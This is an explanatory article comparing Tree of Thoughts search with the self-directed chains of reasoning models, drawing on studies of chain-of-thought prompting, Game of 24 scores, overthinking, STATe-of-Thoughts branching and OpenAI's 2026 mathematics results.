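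*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the search looks like in the text. A blank line usually ends a step, and the next step often opens with a word that sets its direction. "So" or "Then" continues the current line, "Wait" starts a check, and "Alternatively" starts a new approach. In ToT, a program assigns these jobs to the generator, the evaluator and the search procedure.

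| | Tree of Thoughts | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing branches | A prompt asks the model for several next steps | The model turns to another approach in its own text |
| Judging them | Separate calls rate or compare the states | The model comments on its work or carries an approach through to see if it succeeds |
| Going back | The program restores an earlier state | The model restates the earlier point and continues from there |
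| Text that the next step can draw on | The problem and the current line | The problem and everything written so far, including abandoned lines |
| Stopping | Usually after a fixed number of steps | When the model ends its chain or reaches a token limit |
| Cost | Many short calls that repeat the prompt, some of them in parallel | One long output, written in sequence |

A reasoning model's chain contains a record of the approaches it has already tried, whereas ToT's branches have no record of each other's failures. But abandoned text in the chain can mislead later steps, and a model can lose track of facts as its chain grows, while ToT starts each call from a clean state.

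Prompts probably made up about 70 percent of ToT's tokens on the Game of 24. A reasoning model reads the problem only once, but every dead end it explores is billed as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

### Whether models still need a prompt to reason

Many recent models write out their steps without being asked. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how much chain-of-thought prompting still adds for three small models from 2024. Mathstral specialises in mathematics, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models. They gave each model the 1,300 test problems of GSM8K alone, with "Let's think step by step", and with up to 16 worked examples from the dataset.

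| Model | Problem alone | With the instruction | Best score with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The instruction added 14 points for Llama and 2.3 for each of the other two models. On one problem, Llama began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, worked out the right answer of 15, and still gave a wrong final answer. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got 15.

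Worked examples lowered the scores of the two models that already reasoned well. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. Examples each model had generated itself did less harm, or even helped. With the instruction, Mathstral scored 85.5 percent and Qwen scored 91.6 percent.

Formatting alone can distort such scores. Given one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0 percent when a program looked for the dataset's answer format and 86.9 percent when a second prompt asked it for just the final number.

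Comparing a new method to chain-of-thought with worked examples can therefore exaggerate the method's benefit. With Mathstral, a method that only dropped the examples would appear to gain almost ten points.

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) also found that the prompt added little, and explains that small models often write out their steps without being asked. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that written reasoning helps most on symbolic or multi-step problems, and that direct answers do about as well on several other kinds.

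Longer reasoning does not fix every weakness of chain-of-thought. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested 16 models on nine tasks that require inferring a pattern from examples, and chain-of-thought did worse than direct answers. Models were poor at stating the pattern in words, and the extra text put more distance between the examples and the answer. Reasoning models with long chains used much more computation but did not fully overcome the problem.

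### Reasoning models on the Game of 24

The Game of 24 was the best case for ToT, so it is a natural test of search within a single chain. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) tested three reasoning models on the game in June 2025. They did not let the models write code, since code would have made the game trivial, and they averaged the results of three trials.

| Reasoning model | 25 easier puzzles | 25 harder puzzles | All |
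|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

The most common mistake was to conclude that a puzzle had no solution. On the harder set, all three models sometimes produced endless chains, and arithmetic errors seemed to become more frequent as the chains got longer.

These scores probably understate what the models could do on one puzzle at a time. Rahman and Mishra put all 25 puzzles of a set into a single prompt, so each model had to divide its effort among them. Once a model had marked one puzzle unsolvable, it was more likely to mark later ones unsolvable too. The harder set also contains three puzzles twice.

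GPT-4 with ToT solved 74 percent of 100 puzzles in 2023, and Azarmehr and colleagues reached 81 percent with their outside search. The puzzles differ, so these scores can't be used to judge whether the tree or the trained chain is better. Still, the reasoning models of mid-2025 could reach similar scores with no outside search, though their scores varied widely with puzzle difficulty.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports 99.2 percent on another set of Game of 24 puzzles with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A selector chooses one or more perspectives for the model to reason from, and the program combines the answers. MIRAGE used an average of 1.13 perspectives per puzzle, so most puzzles needed a single pass. The result comes from one run, but it suggests that choosing a good starting perspective can replace much of the branching.

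### Steering a trained chain from outside

Even a reasoning model may choose poor directions. Ling and colleagues tested this by having a larger model write the first token of each step and a smaller reasoning model write the rest. The larger model supplied 2.9 percent of the tokens, and average accuracy rose by 6.2 points. The smaller model could evidently carry out better plans than it chose on its own.

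They then built a very small outside search that needs no larger model when it answers. At each blank line, the program pauses the model and tries every word from a short list of possible openings. It scores each opening o as

S(o) = potential(o) + λ × progress(o)

The potential score comes from a component trained to imitate a larger model's choice of opening. The progress score estimates what fraction of the solution would be complete, and λ sets how strongly the search favours short chains. The program picks an opening at random, giving better-scoring openings a higher chance, and the model continues from there. Unlike ToT, this search looks only one token ahead and keeps a single chain.

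Ling and colleagues tested two small models, both distilled from DeepSeek's R1, on competition mathematics, two sets of science questions, and GSM8K. Average accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the reasoning chains became about 22 percent shorter.

The evidence is weaker for the gain in accuracy than for the saving. The largest gain, 7.5 points on the competition problems, amounts to three problems out of 40. Without that set, the average gains are 2.9 and 2.2 points. The experiment also limited every reply to 4,096 tokens, so some of the extra correct answers may come from more chains finishing within the limit.

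Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld tests with Qwen3 14B suggest that a full tree around a reasoning model may help more. Asking a model to imitate a tree in one reply is much less effective. In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted 15 open models to use five reasoning styles, with no outside program. In the ToT style, the model writes several branches and takes a majority vote among them. This style and the other search-like one helped mainly on hard tasks, and only with models above 15 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ordinary chain-of-thought scored highest at every model size.

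Guo, Gu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick a style for each problem. One version learned from labelled examples of the best style. The other used GRPO, with a reward for right answers, a penalty for tokens used, and a bonus for solving a problem in a style of its own.

| Qwen 7B | Game of 24 | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought style | 17.6% | 50.2% |
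| Tree of Thoughts style | 16.4% | 47.8% |
| Short symbolic notes | 24.4% | 52.5% |
| Selector trained on labels | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| Selector trained by GRPO | **34.4%** | **58.8%** |

The tree-like prompt did slightly worse than the plain chain, while training on outcomes nearly doubled the chain's Game of 24 score. Reasoning models learn in a similar way on a much larger scale. They learn from their results which approach suits a problem, so no one has to choose a structure in advance.

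### Thinking too long and stopping too soon

A search of fixed depth and a chain of unlimited length tend to fail in opposite ways. In ToT, the number of steps is usually set before the program is given the problem. That suits the Game of 24, which always takes three equations. But a search limited to four steps can't complete a six-action plan, however good its evaluator is. On a problem that needs two steps, a depth of five adds three steps that can only introduce errors.

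A reasoning model determines the length of its own chain, but it may continue after it has found the answer, which researchers call overthinking. It may recheck a correct result, explore unnecessary branches, or abandon the right answer. A reward based only on correctness doesn't discourage the extra text, so some developers subtract a penalty for token use from the reward, as Guo, Gu and colleagues did.

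Ling and colleagues tested a baseline called NoWait, which stops the model from producing words such as "Wait". Its results show how much of the checking is unnecessary. Average accuracy stayed the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rose by 1.4 points for the 7-billion one, while their output shrank by 17 and 14 percent. But accuracy fell in some cases, such as from 31.1 to 28.9 percent for the smaller model on graduate-level science questions, so some of the checks were probably useful.

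### STATe-of-Thoughts and control over the branches

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) addresses fixed depth by letting the search stop early. Its main criticism of ToT is that the branches are too alike. ToT varies them by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, but this changes the wording more than the idea.

STATe-of-Thoughts branches over a written list of actions instead. One of their examples is an argument for banning single-use plastics. It works as follows.

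1. A controller, which is a model call, reads the current state and picks several actions. One action might combine the subtopic "success of existing bans" with the structure "exemplification".
2. For each action, the program writes the opening of the next step. Here it writes "For example", and the generator continues with California's ban.
3. An evaluator scores the new states, and the program keeps the best ones, as in ToT's beam search.
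4. The controller can pick a FINISH action when the reasoning is sufficient. The generator then writes the final text, as it also does at the maximum depth.
5. The evaluator scores the finished texts, and the program returns the best.

Bamberger and colleagues first tested how varied the branches were on creative-writing prompts. Each method generated eight responses per prompt with Qwen3 30B, and a program counted how many of the eight were really different. STATe-of-Thoughts chose among personality traits and target age groups. The table shows the results at two temperatures.

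| Method | Different responses, T = 0.5 | Different responses, T = 1.0 | Quality, T = 0.5 | Quality, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.68 | 2.41 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 1.97 | 2.78 | 1.72 | 2.40 |
| Chain-of-thought | 2.31 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Chain-of-thought, actions listed in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.76 | 2.59 | 3.23 |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | **4.24** | **4.94** | **3.36** | **3.73** |

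Tree of Thoughts produced less varied responses than plain chain-of-thought, which supports the complaint. Listing the actions in a chain-of-thought prompt closes about a third of the gap between plain chain-of-thought and STATe-of-Thoughts, so most of STATe-of-Thoughts' lead comes from forcing each branch to begin differently.

The quality scores are harder to interpret. They rise with temperature for every method, although more random text is usually worse, so the measure may partly reward variety. The trees were also only one step deep, so the test compares ways of branching and can't show whether a deeper search finds better answers.

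The second test used the record of actions to study what makes an argument persuasive. Bamberger and colleagues generated thousands of arguments, had models judge them in pairs, and fitted a statistical model to predict quality from the order of the actions. They then generated new arguments from untried sequences that the statistical model rated highly. When compared with arguments of the same length, the new arguments beat those from randomly chosen sequences 78.7 percent of the time and those in the top 5 percent of the original set 68.0 percent of the time.

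Another language model chose the winner, and people found the same choices difficult. In a check with 288 participants, the model agreed with the majority on 72 percent of pairs, while two participants agreed with each other on only 56 percent.

STATe-of-Thoughts can't run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because their interfaces don't let a program write the opening of a step. It also has no access to documents, so it can't check whether the claims in an argument are true. It is most useful for tasks with many acceptable answers, when a researcher wants to know which choices led to a good one. A reasoning model's chain has no comparable record of its choices, because they are mixed into ordinary text.

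### A crutch or a way to spend computation

One view is that outside structure compensates for what a model can't yet do alone, so it adds less as training improves the model's own chain. The shrinking benefit of the step-by-step instruction supports this view, as do Tang and Wu's results, in which ToT doubled the Game of 24 score of the small model GPT-4o-mini compared with direct prompting.

However, the weakest models often gain nothing from a tree. Search-like prompts failed with small models in *StyleBench*, and in earlier experiments an 8-billion-parameter generator did no better with ToT than with chain-of-thought on the Game of 24. A tree seems to help most when the model can propose good single steps but can't reliably connect them. As models improve, the tasks that fit this description get harder.

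Another view is that structure lets a model use more computation on one problem, which can help a model of any strength. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* concludes that this is worthwhile when a program can reliably check finished answers, as in mathematics and coding, where reported gains for the surveyed methods range from 10 to 40 percent. These gains are measured against a single greedy chain, so they don't show that a tree beats other ways of using the same number of tokens.

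The survey advises against tree search when the evaluator's ratings predict correctness poorly, when the problem is easy, or when evaluation uses most of the budget. In those cases, re-ranking or voting over a few chains is often better. The survey suggests spending 20 to 30 percent of the computation on evaluation. In Wang, Jain and colleagues' ToT test, GPT-4's ratings took a far larger share.

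OpenAI's recent mathematics results show how far a system can get without structure supplied by the user. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The user did not have to split the problem into thoughts, rate partial proofs or tell the model when to go back.

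OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes earlier attempts in which people did part of this work. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for verification, and picked the best of a few attempts on some problems.

The October papers are evidence about prompting, because OpenAI has not published how the agent works internally. A single prompt could start one very long chain, many parallel chains, or a search with its own evaluator. The results therefore support the claim that users no longer need to design a tree for such problems, but they can't show that a tree is useless.

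The computation was large. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute on average, and OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, or 11 for every family of results. If the average covers only successful problems and the others took as long, each family took about 32 hours of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all its solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per advance.

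The mathematics results also depended on checks outside the chain. For the August results, the model turned each argument into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Many of the October proofs also have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have errors.

An advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies in September to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. If the companies also published this information for failed problems, researchers could compare a single prompt with an outside search at equal cost.
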